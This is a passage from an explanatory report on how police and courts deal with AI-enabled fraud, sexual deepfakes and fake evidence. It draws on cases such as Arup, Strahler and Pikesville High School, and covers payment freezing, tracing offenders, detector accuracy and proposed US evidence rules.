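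Within a week, the employee made 15 transfers totalling HK$200 million (about US$25 million) to five Hong Kong bank accounts. The employee discovered the fraud after raising the matter with head office. All of the money was gone by the time police received a report on 29 January, according to Hong Kong Free Press' *Multinational loses HK$200 million to deepfake video conference scam* (2024).

Police announced the case in February without naming the company. When Fortune (2024) and other outlets identified it as Arup in May, police had made no arrests, and the firm declined to give details during the investigation. The investigation was still open in late June, and police do not appear to have announced an arrest or recovered any of the money since.

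Hong Kong's existing law was adequate here, since fraud carries up to 14 years in prison whatever software produced the video. Police also had five local bank accounts to start from. But an account leads first to the person who opened it, who may have sold or lent it to a gang and know little about the fraud.

Hong Kong police arrested 4,906 people for fraud and money laundering in the first eight months of 2025, and about 70% of them held these "stooge" accounts, according to the Hong Kong government's *LCQ9* of October 2025. By then, the courts had given 169 account holders longer sentences than usual, of 21 to 75 months, to deter others. There were 20,760 deception cases in the first half of that year, so Hong Kong makes far more arrests per case than the English charge figures would suggest. But most of the people arrested are not the ones who plan the frauds.

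### Two groups that police did catch

Hong Kong police have had more success when the offenders were in the city. In August 2023 they arrested nine people, including the alleged leader, on suspicion of conspiracy to defraud. The group had allegedly used stolen identities and a face-swapping program to apply for online loans worth HK$200,000. Police found the group through their own intelligence work rather than a victim's report.

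In a much larger case in October 2024, police arrested 27 people over a romance fraud. Police said the men and women running the scheme swapped their faces for those of attractive women during video calls. Victims in Hong Kong, mainland China, Taiwan, India and Singapore lost HK$360 million. Lo reported in *Hong Kong fraudsters use deepfake tech to swindle love-struck men* that the group worked out of a 4,000 sq ft industrial unit.

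That is nearly twice the loss in the Arup case, and the deepfakes were arguably more advanced, since the victims could talk to the person on screen. The difference was that police could find the offenders in one building, where they could arrest everyone at once and seize the computers. Both groups swapped faces, but police could have caught a group cloning voices in the same industrial unit just as easily.

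Both of these are records of arrests, so they don't show how many of the 36 suspects were later charged or convicted.

### Freezing the money

Police can sometimes get a victim's money back without knowing who took it, and nobody has to prove a crime beyond reasonable doubt first. Transferred money usually sits in the receiving bank account for a short time before the fraudster moves it on. If the bank freezes the account before then, the money can go back to the victim.

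The FBI's Recovery Asset Team has tried to freeze stolen payments since 2018. A victim asks their own bank to recall the payment and files a complaint with the FBI's Internet Crime Complaint Center (IC3), giving the full transaction details. The team then asks the receiving bank to freeze the money. If the money has already moved to a second account, the team tries to follow it there. For transfers abroad, it works with the US Treasury's financial crime unit, FBI staff in embassies and foreign police.

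In 2025 the team took on 3,900 cases involving $1.16 billion and froze $679 million, or 58%. Frozen money has not yet been returned to victims, but this is a very good result compared with the prosecution figures. One freeze also helped a second victim. In March 2025 the team froze an account that had received over $1.3 million from an elderly home buyer in Missouri. The next month a city government in Oregon sent more than $6 million to the same account, and the bank, which already knew about the fraud, helped to get the transfer recalled. The account's owner was also a scam victim.

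However, the 58% applies only to cases the team took on, and those were 0.4% of all complaints in 2025. The $679 million is about 3% of all losses reported to IC3. People over 60 made 201,266 complaints, and the team acted in 642 of their cases. Some victims report too late, and others have paid in ways a bank can't reverse.

Cryptocurrency is the biggest of these gaps for AI-related fraud. Of the $893 million in losses that the FBI labels AI-related, $659 million (74%) came from complaints that also mention cryptocurrency. A victim may send cryptocurrency straight to a wallet that the fraudster controls, in which case there is no bank to ask for a freeze. If the victim first sent money from a bank to a cryptocurrency exchange, it may still be possible to stop it, but only while the money is at the exchange.

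The FBI also tries to reach fraud victims before they have sent all their money. Through Operation Level Up, agents contacted 3,780 victims of cryptocurrency investment fraud in 2025, 78% of whom did not know they were being defrauded. The FBI estimates that contacting them saved them $226 million. This figure is much less certain than the amount frozen, because the FBI has to guess how much the victims would otherwise have lost.

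A case in Singapore shows how quickly victims and police have to act. In March 2025 a company employee joined a Zoom call with a deepfake of the chief executive and then, on 26 March, transferred more than US$499,000 to a local company account. The fraudsters sent nearly all of it on to Hong Kong. Their request for another US$1.4 million the next day exposed the fraud. By 28 March Singapore's Anti-Scam Centre, the police unit that handles such cases, was working with its overseas counterpart. The Singapore Police Force's *Singapore And Hong Kong Police Force Recover Over $670,000 In A Scam* (2025) reports that the two forces recovered over S$670,000, about the full amount.

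The method was almost the same as in the Arup case, and the money again went to local accounts first. But the Singapore victim made one payment and realised the fraud within about a day, while the Arup employee kept paying for up to a week. If the Singapore fraudsters had been less greedy, the money might well have disappeared too.

Recovery rates are much lower in older cases. In April 2025, police from Hong Kong, Singapore and several other places arrested 1,858 people and froze more than 32,000 bank accounts in a joint operation against fraud. The operation covered more than 9,200 frauds, in which victims had lost over HK$1.5 billion. Police intercepted about HK$160 million, or roughly 11%, according to the Hong Kong government. In many of these cases, the fraudsters had presumably transferred the money long before the operation.

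Freezing payments also leaves the offender free to try again. It makes fraud less profitable, but a gang that can generate thousands of convincing messages at almost no cost can afford to have some payments frozen.

### AI-assisted hacking

Hacking victims have fewer options than fraud victims when police can't find the attacker, because no bank can recall stolen data. AI has also made some attacks easier to launch. In a 2026 report cited by TechTarget, the security company KnowBe4 found AI-generated elements in about 86% of phishing emails, which trick people into handing over passwords and other details. AI-written messages lack the spelling and grammar mistakes that used to give many phishing emails away. The figure suggests that attackers use AI widely, but it doesn't measure how many more people they deceive with it.

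Phishing and the theft of online accounts increased in Hong Kong in the first five months of 2026, even though technology crime overall fell by 13.9%, according to the Legislative Council paper. AI may be one reason, but both crimes were common long before criminals had it.

If AI leads to more hacking, the record so far gives little reason to expect prosecutions to keep up. Police in England and Wales brought charges for about 0.1% of the computer misuse offences recorded in the year to March 2025.

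## How do investigators find out who is responsible?

Investigators usually identify a suspect by tracing the account that sent an AI-made image, following the payments and internet connections behind that account, and looking at who had a reason to target the victim. They rarely identify anyone from the image itself. They usually find evidence about the AI tool last, on a phone or computer that police have already taken from a suspect.

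### From an account to an address

Investigators first need to preserve what the victim received. A screenshot shows what a post looked like, but they also need its web address, the username and the exact time. Offenders delete posts and rename accounts, and platforms delete old records on their own schedules. In the United States, police can require a company to preserve its existing records for 90 days, and extend that by another 90, while they get legal authority to see them. If the victim waits several months to report, the evidence may already be gone.

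Police then ask the platform for its account records. These usually include the name, email address and phone number that the user supplied, and a log of the internet protocol (IP) addresses the user connected from. American investigators can get these details with a subpoena but need a judge's warrant to read private messages. Users often invent a name, but a phone number or payment card is harder to fake and leads investigators to another company with its own records. Platforms abroad may answer slowly or not at all.

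An IP address is a number that identifies a connection to the internet. The internet provider that holds the address can look up which customer was using it at a given moment, but only if it still has the log. British ministers can order providers to keep these records for up to 12 months, while the US has no general requirement to keep them. Mobile networks also assign one address to many customers at the same time. To tell them apart, the provider needs an extra number from the platform's log, and many platforms don't record that number.

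Anonymising services also hinder investigators by hiding the user's internet address. A virtual private network (VPN) passes the user's traffic through its own computers, so the platform receives the VPN's address instead of the user's. If the VPN company keeps no logs, investigators cannot trace the user through it. The Tor network sends traffic through several volunteers' computers in turn, and none of them can identify both the user and the site they are visiting.

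Even when police correctly match an IP address to an internet account, they identify only the customer who pays the bill. They can use that information to work out which home to search, but not which resident was at the keyboard.

### What police look for on a device

Police with an address and a search warrant can seize phones and computers. Modern phones are encrypted, and forensic software can't always get past the passcode. In England, a suspect who defies a formal notice to unlock a device can get up to two years in prison, or five in a case involving indecent images of children. American courts disagree about whether they can force a suspect to reveal a passcode.

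Investigators can also read encrypted messages on an unlocked phone. A company that offers end-to-end encryption can't read its users' messages, so a warrant to the company won't produce them, but the sender and the recipient both have readable copies. A former US soldier named Herrera used encrypted apps to collect CSAM, and investigators who seized his devices in May 2024 found tens of thousands of files, according to the U.S. Department of Justice.

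In a deepfake case, examiners look for nudification apps, browser history, the suspect's prompts and the ordinary photos used to make the fake. A source photo can be especially strong evidence because the face, pose and background may match the fake exactly. In Iowa, examiners established that Jack Erselius had used his own devices to make sexual images of real girls. He was sentenced in July 2026 to 15 years in prison for receiving child sexual abuse material and for 11 counts of cyberstalking, the U.S. Department of Justice announced. Cyberstalking is the federal offence of using phones or the internet to harass or frighten someone.

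Prompts can also reveal what a suspect was thinking. When an Ohio man named Lidderdale pleaded guilty to threatening more than 30 public officials, the U.S. Department of Justice noted that he had asked ChatGPT what charges and sentence he could face. If several people share a computer, examiners can check what else the user did in the same session. For example, if the user logged into a personal bank account two minutes before making a deepfake, that is strong evidence that the account holder made it.

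Working in the other direction, from an image to the tool and then to the user, is much harder. Kolina Koltai, a researcher at the investigative journalism group Bellingcat, says in Michigan Public's *Law enforcement is trying to combat abusive AI* (2026) that it is extremely difficult to tell which service someone used without access to their device or browser history. There are too many services to ask each one, and the companies behind them hide. Bellingcat's *Behind a Secretive Global Network of Non-Consensual Deepfake Pornography* (2024) found that four large nudification tools each ran near-identical sites under several web addresses, and connected the four by comparing domain registration records. That technique could help police find the people who supply these tools, but not their customers.

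Some offenders use an open-weight model, an AI model whose files anyone can download and run on a private computer, so no company has a record of what they made. The lack of a record matters most at the start of an investigation, when police have an image and no suspect. Once police seize the computer, the offender's use of a local model may even help them, because the computer holds the model files and any images the user hasn't deleted. Some popular image programs also save the prompt inside each picture by default. Social media platforms usually remove the prompt when someone uploads the picture, so the copy a victim sees there probably won't contain it.

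### United States v. Strahler

James Strahler, of Columbus, Ohio, was the first person convicted under the Take It Down Act. He confessed to police within two days of the first woman's report but went on harassing women for another five months.

The messages began in December 2024, according to the U.S. Department of Justice's *Columbus man pleads guilty to cyberstalking exes, creating AI-generated obscene material*. Beck's *Fake Images and Real Victims* uses the criminal complaint to describe what happened to the first woman. She received violent voicemails and nude pictures of herself from unknown numbers. She had taken some of the pictures herself, but others, which she had never seen, showed her changing and using the bathroom. She also received AI-generated videos that depicted her having sex with various men, including her father. Strahler, a former partner, texted her his sympathy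 and offered to leave his phone on in case she needed him.

After almost two weeks she went to the police in Hilliard, a suburb of Columbus. Pictures taken inside her home must have left them with few suspects. Officers questioned Strahler two days later, and he admitted sending the messages.

Local authorities charged him with several misdemeanours (minor offences) on 5 January 2025, according to *First ‘Take It Down Act’ Sentencing Puts Man Behind Bars* (Cole, 2026). He was also served with an order not to contact the woman. Ohio had no law specifically about deepfakes, and Congress had not yet passed the Take It Down Act.

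In April one of the woman's co-workers began to receive the images. Police warned Strahler to stop, but the messages continued, and the woman got calls that appeared to come from her bosses' numbers. Police brought more misdemeanour charges, and he posted a $50,000 bond. In June other women reported harassment. Local police handed the case to the FBI, which arrested him that month. The federal court file opened on 23 June, according to Law360's *USA v. Strahler* (2025).

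The search of Strahler's phone showed that he had targeted two more former partners, and the Justice Department later counted at least six women. He had installed more than 24 AI platforms and over 100 web-based models. He had put the faces of local boys into sexual videos and posted more than 700 images to a website dedicated to child sexual abuse. In Beck's account, investigators examined the phone after the April messages. If that is right, a search in January might have uncovered some of the other victims months earlier.

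Beck dates Strahler's guilty plea to July, but the Justice Department announced it on 7 April 2026. On 8 September a judge sentenced Strahler to 15 years in prison.

The Take It Down Act accounts for at most two years of that 15-year sentence, the maximum for a deepfake of an adult. It could only cover what he published after 19 May 2025, about five weeks before the federal case opened. He also admitted two counts of cyberstalking, each carrying up to five years. These maximums total 12 years, so at least three years must come from the remaining charge, producing obscene images of child sexual abuse. Federal prosecutors could have brought that charge and the cyberstalking charges without the Act.

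### Shannon and Hernandez

Strahler's victims knew him, but most of the women in the next two Take It Down Act cases were celebrities or politicians, so police couldn't start by asking a victim who might have done it. On 20 May 2026, the U.S. Department of Justice announced separate complaints against Cornelius Shannon, 51, of New Jersey, and Arturo Hernandez, 20, of Texas, in *Two Individuals Arrested for Publishing AI Deepfake Pornography*. Since the Act took effect, Shannon had allegedly published at least 360 albums of deepfakes showing about 90 women. Hernandez had allegedly published about 113 albums showing about 50 women, some of whom he knew.

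Shannon allegedly used a photograph of himself as his profile picture. FBI agents compared it with driving licence records and surveillance photos, according to Tech Newsday's *FBI arrests two men in major crackdown on AI deepfake porn* (2026).

Hernandez was more careful, and used anonymous email addresses and account names. But he chose similar usernames on different sites, according to FindLaw's summary of the complaint. He also had an Instagram account in his own name that included an email address associated with the uploads. The IP address behind the posts matched the town where he went to high school. That alone could not identify him, but investigators also had PayPal, Apple and Instagram records. He had saved a picture on Instagram that was later used to make a deepfake with more than 36,000 views.

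He may have left so many records partly because he wanted customers. 6abc's *Texas man accused of taking photos of women he knows* (2026) quotes a message from his account promising new fakes every few days and "No free requests". Taking payments or building a following is hard without keeping the same account from week to week.

Both men allegedly posted for about a year after the Act took effect. Their albums had been viewed hundreds of thousands or millions of times, so the material was not hard to find. The delay probably had more to do with when the FBI started looking and how long it took to build a case than with any technical barrier. These are still allegations. In July 2026, Shannon was free on a $50,000 bond awaiting trial, and Strahler was the only person convicted under the Act.

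### When a platform makes the report

Some investigations start without a report from a victim or the public. US law requires platforms to report any apparent CSAM they become aware of to a national clearing house, which runs the CyberTipline and passes the reports to police. Platforms have no equivalent duty to report intimate images of adults.

In January 2025 a child exploitation task force in Ohio received several CyberTipline reports about Austin Pittman's activity on Kik, a messaging app, according to the U.S. Department of Justice's *Hilliard man sentenced to 14 years in prison* (2026). Officers searched his home in April. On his phone they found images of real children he had access to, some of them secretly recorded. He had used AI to alter the images so that the girls appeared nude. He was arrested that month and pleaded guilty in December.

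Police found Pittman through material he distributed on Kik that showed an adult abusing a real child, not through his AI images. Platforms find much of this material by checking uploads against digital fingerprints of known images, and a newly made deepfake has no fingerprint on file. If Pittman had made AI images but never shared older material, the same system might well have missed him.

### Undercover on Telegram

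Police in South Korea found one suspect by joining the group where he allegedly shared deepfakes. Jung (2026), in *Police officer arrested over AI-generated sexual deepfakes*, reports that police in Busan got court approval in December 2025 to enter a Telegram chat room under a false identity. An investigator watched the room for several months before identifying one of the suspected distributors, a serving traffic officer in Seoul.

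Police seized his phone in August 2026 and arrested him on 16 September. The search warrant cited three deepfakes. The phone and his other belongings held about 5,600 illegal images and videos, including roughly 2,600 deepfakes and 1,600 items of CSAM. Police allege that he made more than 400 of the deepfakes himself, starting in March 2022, and that these depicted people he knew.

Anyone in a Telegram group can read what its members post, so an undercover officer who joins doesn't need to break encryption or wait for Telegram to cooperate. But the method is slow. This inquiry took about nine months from court approval to arrest, and police can hardly spend that long on every chat room.

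The officer had already been investigated for a similar offence before he joined the police. Prosecutors reportedly gave him a suspended indictment, meaning they chose not to take him to court. Pittman had also been investigated before, in 2024 at the Fort Bragg army base, over 47 files uploaded to Kik. Strahler had confessed months before his federal arrest. In all three cases, the authorities knew the man's name well before the investigation that led to a serious charge.

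### Stalkers who use AI

Joshua Stilman, of Michigan, made sexual deepfakes of a social media influencer from pictures she had posted publicly. Anyone could have used those pictures, so the deepfakes gave little clue to who had made them. But Stilman also sent her private messages for weeks in February and March 2025, and threatened to show the deepfakes to her nearly 100,000 followers if she stopped replying. A platform can record another connection each time someone logs in to send a message. Stilman pleaded guilty to cyberstalking in January 2026. The U.S. Department of Justice's *Commerce Township man pleads guilty to using AI-generated pornography to cyberstalk* (2026) credits the victim's persistence for the result.

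Distance from the victim doesn't necessarily protect an offender, at least within one country. WDEF's *New York man accused of harassing Georgia student with AI-generated nudes* (2026) reports that a man in New York faces a federal cyberstalking charge over a months-long campaign against a college student in Georgia.

James Florence, a Massachusetts man who pleaded guilty to cyberstalking in 2025, set up chatbots that impersonated a woman and gave them her home address so that they could invite strangers to visit her. The victim of such a scheme may never receive a message from the stalker himself, and the strangers know only that they were talking to a chatbot or to someone they believed was the victim. But the chatbot has to run on somebody's website, and if the site keeps records, its operator can tell police which account created the chatbot and what instructions the user wrote.

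### Who is hard to find?

All of these men were caught, so their cases can't show how often tracing fails, and careful offenders are surely missing from them. The English police figures are a better guide. Most intimate image abuse cases have a named suspect, while very few fraud reports contain a viable lead.

Much of this difference probably comes from what the offender wants. A former partner usually wants the victim to know someone is watching or punishing her, and she can often guess who. A man who posts deepfakes for an audience needs an account that people can follow. A fraudster needs only one payment and can then abandon the account, the phone number and the fake face.

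Sexual deepfakes are about as hard to trace as fraud when the offender hides his identity as a fraudster would. If a stranger takes a woman's photo from the internet, makes the image on his own computer, posts it once through a VPN and never contacts her, police may have no leads. The platform can still remove the image but may have no useful information about who posted it.

People who make deepfakes and keep them to themselves are even harder to find. Police in Baytown, Texas, learned of one alleged case only because a college debate coach's girlfriend found a video on his phone of a woman they both knew, according to *Baytown debate coach accused of creating sexually explicit AI deepfake video* (Shay, 2026).

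## Can police and courts tell fake evidence from real?

When a case depends on whether a recording or image is fake, police and courts can often find out, but mostly from records of where the file came from and who had it. Neither people nor detectors (software that estimates whether AI made or altered a recording or image) can reliably tell from the content alone. In many prosecutions over sexual deepfakes, nobody has to prove that the image is fake.

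### When a case depends on the answer

If a man emails a nude picture of his former partner to her colleagues, English prosecutors don't have to prove whether he photographed her or used a nudification tool, because the offence of sharing intimate images covers both real and fake ones. UN News says some police ask victims whether they are sure the picture isn't real, but the answer makes no difference to this charge.

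The Take It Down Act covers real images and deepfakes in separate paragraphs but sets the same maximum sentence for publishing either. The maximum differs only for threats. Threatening to publish a real image of an adult carries up to two years in prison, compared with 18 months for a deepfake.

Other charges do require prosecutors to prove that an image is fake or that it is real. England's creation offence applies only to fakes, though a suspect's prompts and source photos will usually show that an image is fake. In the United States, some CSAM charges require proof that the image shows a real child, and in the Anderegg case a federal judge dismissed a charge of privately possessing AI-made images. A defendant with real photographs therefore has a reason to claim that AI made them. Prosecutors can respond by identifying the child or by finding the ordinary photo that the offender altered.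 English prosecutors rarely face this problem because the law on pseudo-photographs also covers realistic fakes.

The question matters most when someone uses a fake to deceive the authorities or to accuse another person. *North Bethesda woman to pay $1K to police for AI prank* (Planas, 2026) describes a Maryland woman who drew a police response with an AI image of a man on the couch in her apartment. She agreed to pay the police $1,000 to have the charges dismissed. That fake took up some police time, but a fake recording of a crime or a threat could put an innocent person in prison.

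### How examiners check a file

Examiners first try to get the original file. Phones usually store metadata with a photo or recording, such as the time, the device and any editing software. People can change these details, and messaging apps and social networks often remove them. A victim's screenshot therefore gives an examiner much less information than the file on the offender's phone.

Storage logs can show that a file has not changed since it was saved, but not that its content was real. *What the Canadian Judicial Council Says About AI and Deepfake Evidence* (Lee, 2026) describes new guidance that warns judges about this. For example, if someone plays a deepfake on a laptop and films the screen with a phone, the phone will hold an unaltered recording of a fake.

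Some cameras and AI tools attach a provenance record, a signed note of what produced the file and how it was edited. Some AI companies also hide a watermark in their models' output. A company's watermark is good evidence that its model made an image, but a missing watermark means little, because each company has its own system and there is no universal check. According to *Proof Is Becoming a Subscription* (Brinsa, 2026), Shira Anderson, a policy counsel at OpenAI, made this point to US federal rule-makers in October 2026. Someone who runs an open-weight model at home can also often switch the watermark off. Most genuine photos have no provenance record, so a missing record doesn't make a photo suspicious.

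Examiners can also study the content itself. In a photo, they may compare the directions of shadows or look for the faint noise pattern that a particular camera's sensor leaves in its pictures. In a recording, a sudden change in background noise may show where someone joined two clips. AI generators also leave statistical traces, but these vary between models and can disappear when a company releases a new version. This is also why the Canadian guidance tells judges not to trust their own eyes.

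Comparing a suspected fake with its source photo is often more convincing, because an examiner can show a jury the two pictures side by side. This works only if someone finds the source, and a model trained on many photos of a person may produce a picture that matches none of them.

Much of the best evidence that a file is fake comes from outside the file. Daniel Capra, the law professor who drafts evidence rules for the US federal courts, has listed eight kinds of fact that could support a claim of fakery. They include inconsistent timestamps, a missing original, a gap in the record of who held the file, and known use of AI tools by the person offering it as evidence. Brinsa counts at most two of the eight as things someone could see or hear in the file itself.

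### How often people and detectors are right

Wang, Cerrone and Sevier, researchers at Florida State University, asked 1,783 adults, including judges, lawyers and law students, to classify 28 items as authentic or AI-generated. Overall, the participants did slightly worse than chance, according to Legal Theory Blog's *Wang, Cerrone & Sevier on the Authentication Illusion* (2026). They did about as well as chance on images and audio, and worse on video and text. Legal training made no difference, and confidence was a poor guide to accuracy.

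Participants too often accepted fake images and audio as genuine and dismissed genuine video and text as fake. A jury with the same tendencies could believe a cloned voice and doubt a real video of an assault.

Juries should do better than the study's participants, because they hear where a recording came from and what other witnesses say about it. The participants also knew that some of the items were AI-generated, which may have made them suspicious of the real ones. But the study is strong evidence against letting a judge decide whether a recording is real just by watching it.

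Deepfake detectors do much worse on material from the internet than on the collections that researchers use to develop them. The benchmark Deepfake-Eval-2024, published in 2025, tested them on images, audio and video that people had shared online during 2024. Open-source detectors scored 45 to 50% lower on it than on older benchmarks, using a standard measure of how well a detector separates fake from real. Commercial detectors did better, but not as well as human forensic analysts. AI generators have improved a great deal since 2024, so detectors may do even worse on the latest fakes.

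South Korea's police introduced their own detector in March 2024. They put its detection rate at about 80% and said they would use the results to guide investigations rather than as evidence. Lee writes that the Canadian guidance similarly treats commercial detectors as useful for screening but not reliable enough to decide whether an item is real. A party that relies on one in court should have an expert explain its method and error rates.

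Even a much better detector would give many false alarms if fakes were rare. Suppose, for illustration, that a court receives 1,000 exhibits, 20 of them fake, and that the detector catches 95% of fakes and wrongly flags 5% of real exhibits. On average, it would flag 19 fakes and 49 real exhibits.

| | Flagged as fake | Not flagged | Total |
|---|---|---|---|
| Fake exhibits | 19 | 1 | 20 |
| Real exhibits | 49 | 931 | 980 |
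| Total | 68 | 932 | 1,000 |

Only 19 of the 68 flagged exhibits (28%) are fake. A court that excluded all 68 would keep out the 19 fakes but also lose 49 genuine exhibits, some of them perhaps a victim's only evidence.

The same detector is far more useful on exhibits that someone already has good reason to doubt. If 200 of 1,000 such exhibits are fake, it flags 190 fake ones and 40 real ones, so 83% of its flags are right. A flag could then justify a closer look, but it falls well short of proof beyond reasonable doubt.

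Anderson told the rule-makers that she doesn't expect any scientific method to be able to detect AI images in future. Devin Norder, a product director at Meta, told them that people can't distinguish the output of recent models from authentic material. Brinsa points out that both have worked on the labelling systems that would replace detection. That work gives them relevant expertise, but it may also make them more likely to believe that labels are the solution.

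### The fake recording at Pikesville High School

In January 2024 a recording spread online in which Eric Eiswert, the principal of Pikesville High School near Baltimore, seemed to insult Black students and Jewish parents. Eiswert said from the start that it was fake. The school district removed him from the school while police investigated, and police had to guard his home because of threats against him.

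Price (2024) reported in The Baltimore Sun that three employees had received the recording by email at about 10 p.m. on 16 January, half an hour before it went viral. One was the athletic director, Dazhon Darien. Another was a teacher whom the voice in the recording insulted. She sent it to several news organisations and to a student, who spread it around the school.

Detectives had a suspect early on, because Eiswert named Darien. Eiswert had been investigating whether Darien misused about $1,900 of school money, and had told him the school might not renew his contract. The vice-principal, whom many listeners took to be the other person in the conversation, told police it never happened.

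The email came from a Gmail account in the name of TJ Foust. WMAR's *Disgruntled ex athletic director allegedly created AI racist rant* reported that Darien denied knowing anyone of that name. Over two months, detectives obtained records from Google, AT&T and T-Mobile that led to an internet address registered to Darien's grandmother. The account's recovery phone number was Darien's.

School network logs added weaker evidence. Darien had used OpenAI tools and Microsoft's Bing Chat on three days, the last being the day before the email. Police described these as large language models, which mainly write text, so the logs don't show that he cloned a voice. On this point, the court papers contained only the claim that such models can "tell users what steps to take to create synthetic media" (quoted in Fortune, 2024).

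Police also asked two outside experts to examine the recording. A professor at the University of Colorado Denver found "traces of AI-generated content" and said that someone had added background noise afterwards to make it more realistic. A professor at the University of California, Berkeley, found that someone had spliced several recordings together. Splicing shows manipulation, but people could do it long before AI.

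The police chief announced that he had "conclusive evidence" that the recording was not authentic. The experts were more cautious. Michigan Public's *A Baltimore-area teacher is accused of using AI* (2024) reports that they found it suspicious and unlikely to be authentic. The account records, rather than either expert's finding, pointed to Darien, and they would have been just as damaging if he had hired a person to imitate the voice.

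Officers arrested Darien on 25 April 2024, more than three months after the recording appeared. He faced charges of theft, stalking, retaliating against a witness and disrupting school activities. In April 2025 he entered an Alford plea to the school disruption charge, a misdemeanour, and received four months in jail, according to Newsday. With an Alford plea, the defendant accepts that prosecutors have enough evidence to convict but doesn't admit guilt. Because of the plea, no jury had to decide whether the expert analysis was convincing.

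The local state's attorney pointed out that disrupting school activities carries only six months in jail. He supported a Maryland bill against using AI to impersonate people, but it did not pass in 2025. Eiswert did not return to Pikesville that school year and later became principal of another school in the county.

While searching Darien's phone and other devices during the investigation, police also found evidence that he had sexually exploited children. In November 2026 a federal judge sentenced him to 20 years in prison for exploiting eight boys aged 14 to 17, according to WCBM's *Former Baltimore County athletic director sentenced for child exploitation crimes* (2026).

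### How a recording gets into evidence

Before a jury can consider a recording, the party offering it has to authenticate it, which means showing that it is what they say it is. Rule 901(a) of the US Federal Rules of Evidence sets a low standard for this. The judge decides only whether a reasonable jury could find the recording genuine, and the jury then decides whether it is. Testimony from a witness who was there, or who recognises a voice, is usually enough.

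If someone had offered the Pikesville recording in federal court before any expert examined it, a colleague's testimony that the voice was Eiswert's might well have satisfied this standard. The colleague could have been honest, because a good clone would sound like Eiswert to anyone who knew him.

The Advisory Committee on Evidence Rules (2026), which proposes changes to the federal rules, has drafted a new Rule 901(c) for disputes over whether evidence is AI-generated. A party who says that generative AI fabricated an item would first have to present enough evidence for a reasonable person to agree. If they did, the other side would have to persuade the judge that the item is more likely authentic than not. According to the draft, testimony from a witness with knowledge won't ordinarily meet this higher standard, because the witness may have been fooled too.

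The initial hurdle makes sense given how rare fakes seem to be. Without it, anyone could force the other side to pay for an expert just by claiming that an item is a deepfake. But the hurdle may be hard to clear for a defendant who can't afford an expert, and the draft leaves open whether a sworn denial ("I never said that") would be enough. Wang, Cerrone and Sevier propose a lower hurdle, which would require only a specific, articulable reason to believe that AI generated or materially altered the item.

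Rule 901(c) would have little effect on deepfakes that are themselves the subject of a prosecution. According to Brinsa, the current draft doesn't apply when a party offers a deepfake to prove that it is one. The rule would matter more for other evidence in such a case, such as a voicemail in which the defendant seems to threaten the victim.

The committee has also drafted a rule on evidence that openly comes from AI, such as the output of face recognition software. Under the proposed Rule 707, such output must meet the same reliability standards as expert testimony if a party offers it without an expert. The version published for comment in August 2025 covered all "machine-generated" evidence, which most commenters thought too broad. A May 2026 redraft covers only AI, requires advance notice to the other side, and ordinarily requires an expert to explain how the system produced its result.

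The redrafted Rule 707 would presumably apply if a prosecutor wanted to show a jury a detector's score. Under the accompanying note, judges should consider whether anyone has tested the system in circumstances similar to those of the case. A detector that its developer tested on clean studio audio could fall short on this point if the exhibit were a compressed clip from a messaging app.

Neither proposal is in force. In May 2026 the committee decided not to publish the new version of Rule 707 yet, and its parent body also took no action on the rule in June, according to the law firm Proskauer. The committee also concluded in May that Rule 901(c) was not needed for now because few courts had encountered deepfakes, but it wants to keep a finished text ready in case that changes. It heard from technical experts in October, but Law360's *Judiciary Stuck In AI Rulemaking Rut As Attys, Judges Protest*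 describes officials as "inching toward mothballing" the project.

Canada has chosen guidance over new rules. Under the guidance, judges should keep authentication separate from how much an item proves, so a court can admit a video and still give it little weight. The guidance also suggests asking who vouches for the item. A witness who says "I received this video from another person" can confirm only that they have the file.

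### Defendants who say that real evidence is fake

As deepfakes become more familiar, guilty people can more plausibly dismiss real recordings as AI-made, an advantage known as the liar's dividend. In the rulings that the American committee and the Canadian guidance cite, judges have given little weight to such claims when nothing supported them.

In the Ontario case *R. v. Medow* (2025), the judge agreed that deepfakes are real and getting better, but gave no weight to a claim, made without evidence, that someone had manipulated police body-camera footage. In *United States v. Peterson* (2019), a federal appeals court upheld a judge's refusal to let the defence demonstrate how easy it is to fake a text message. Nothing connected the demonstration to the messages in Peterson's case.

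Lawyers who claim without evidence that a video is fake risk losing a judgment they have won. In 2021 a federal court in New York overturned a judgment for the defendant in a civil case after defence counsel told the jury, without any basis, that the plaintiff's videos were "manufactured".

False claims also seem to be uncommon, at least in federal courts. In January 2026 the Federal Judicial Center, the research agency of the US federal courts, surveyed federal judges, and 931 (45%) responded. Fifteen of the respondents (1.6%) said a litigant had challenged a photo, video or audio recording as a deepfake, and most of those fifteen had seen it only once. Some of the challenges may have been justified, so false ones could be even rarer. According to Esquire Solutions' *Federal Judges Set Bar for Deepfake Evidence Challenges*, the survey also found that an unsupported objection would fail in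 most federal courtrooms.

The survey didn't include state courts, which handle most American criminal cases and where fakes may be more common. Brinsa cites a Virginia judge who told Law.com that family disputes now produce many fakes. The survey also can't show how often jurors privately doubt a genuine video that no lawyer has challenged, and the experiment by Wang, Cerrone and Sevier gives some reason to worry about this.

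Police who collect better evidence make it harder for defendants to claim falsely that it is fake. A defendant can plausibly suggest that someone edited a screenshot, but will find it much harder to dispute a message that appears on both people's phones and in the platform's records. In the English cases where officers left a victim's friends to take screenshots, or gave the suspect time to wipe his phone, prosecutors may be unable to show who sent the image, and the defence can more easily question whether the messages are real.

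Existing law lets judges punish people who submit fake evidence, but only if someone notices that it is fake. In *Mendones v. Cushman & Wakefield*, a civil case, a California court found that videos submitted as evidence appeared to be AI-generated and ended the case as a sanction.

Brinsa describes a federal case in Texas in which a confidential informant gave the government fabricated audiovisual material that helped produce an indictment. Nobody has established whether AI was involved. Prosecutors later had the case dismissed without giving a reason on the docket, and the fabrication came out in open court only when a judge sentenced the informant for obstruction of justice. Rule-makers learned of it because one judge mentioned it in a survey.

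## What happens when the offender or the platform is abroad?

A court can often try a crime committed from another country, but police may be unable to get the evidence or arrest the suspect. Suppose a man in Toronto posts a sexual deepfake of a woman in Leeds on an American platform. An English court may have authority over the case, but a company in California holds the records that identify him, and only Canadian police can arrest him.

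Many cases need evidence from abroad even when everyone involved lives in the same town. Police in Leeds, for example, might have to ask a Californian company who was behind an account even if the suspect lived two streets away from the victim.

### Which courts have authority?

Countries mainly prosecute crimes that happen on their own territory, but an online crime can happen in several countries at once. English courts can try a fraud if the victim lost the money in England or Wales, wherever the fraudster was. For many other offences, they ask whether a substantial part of the conduct took place in the country, which can be disputed when a foreigner uploads a picture from abroad.

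South Korean law also covers crimes that foreigners commit abroad against Koreans, but only if the conduct is a crime where they did it. A South Korean court therefore probably can't try a foreigner who makes a sexual deepfake of a Korean woman and keeps it to himself, if that is legal in the country where he does it.

A country's authority to try someone doesn't allow its police to search that person's home abroad or force a foreign company to hand over its records. The police need help from the other country or the company.

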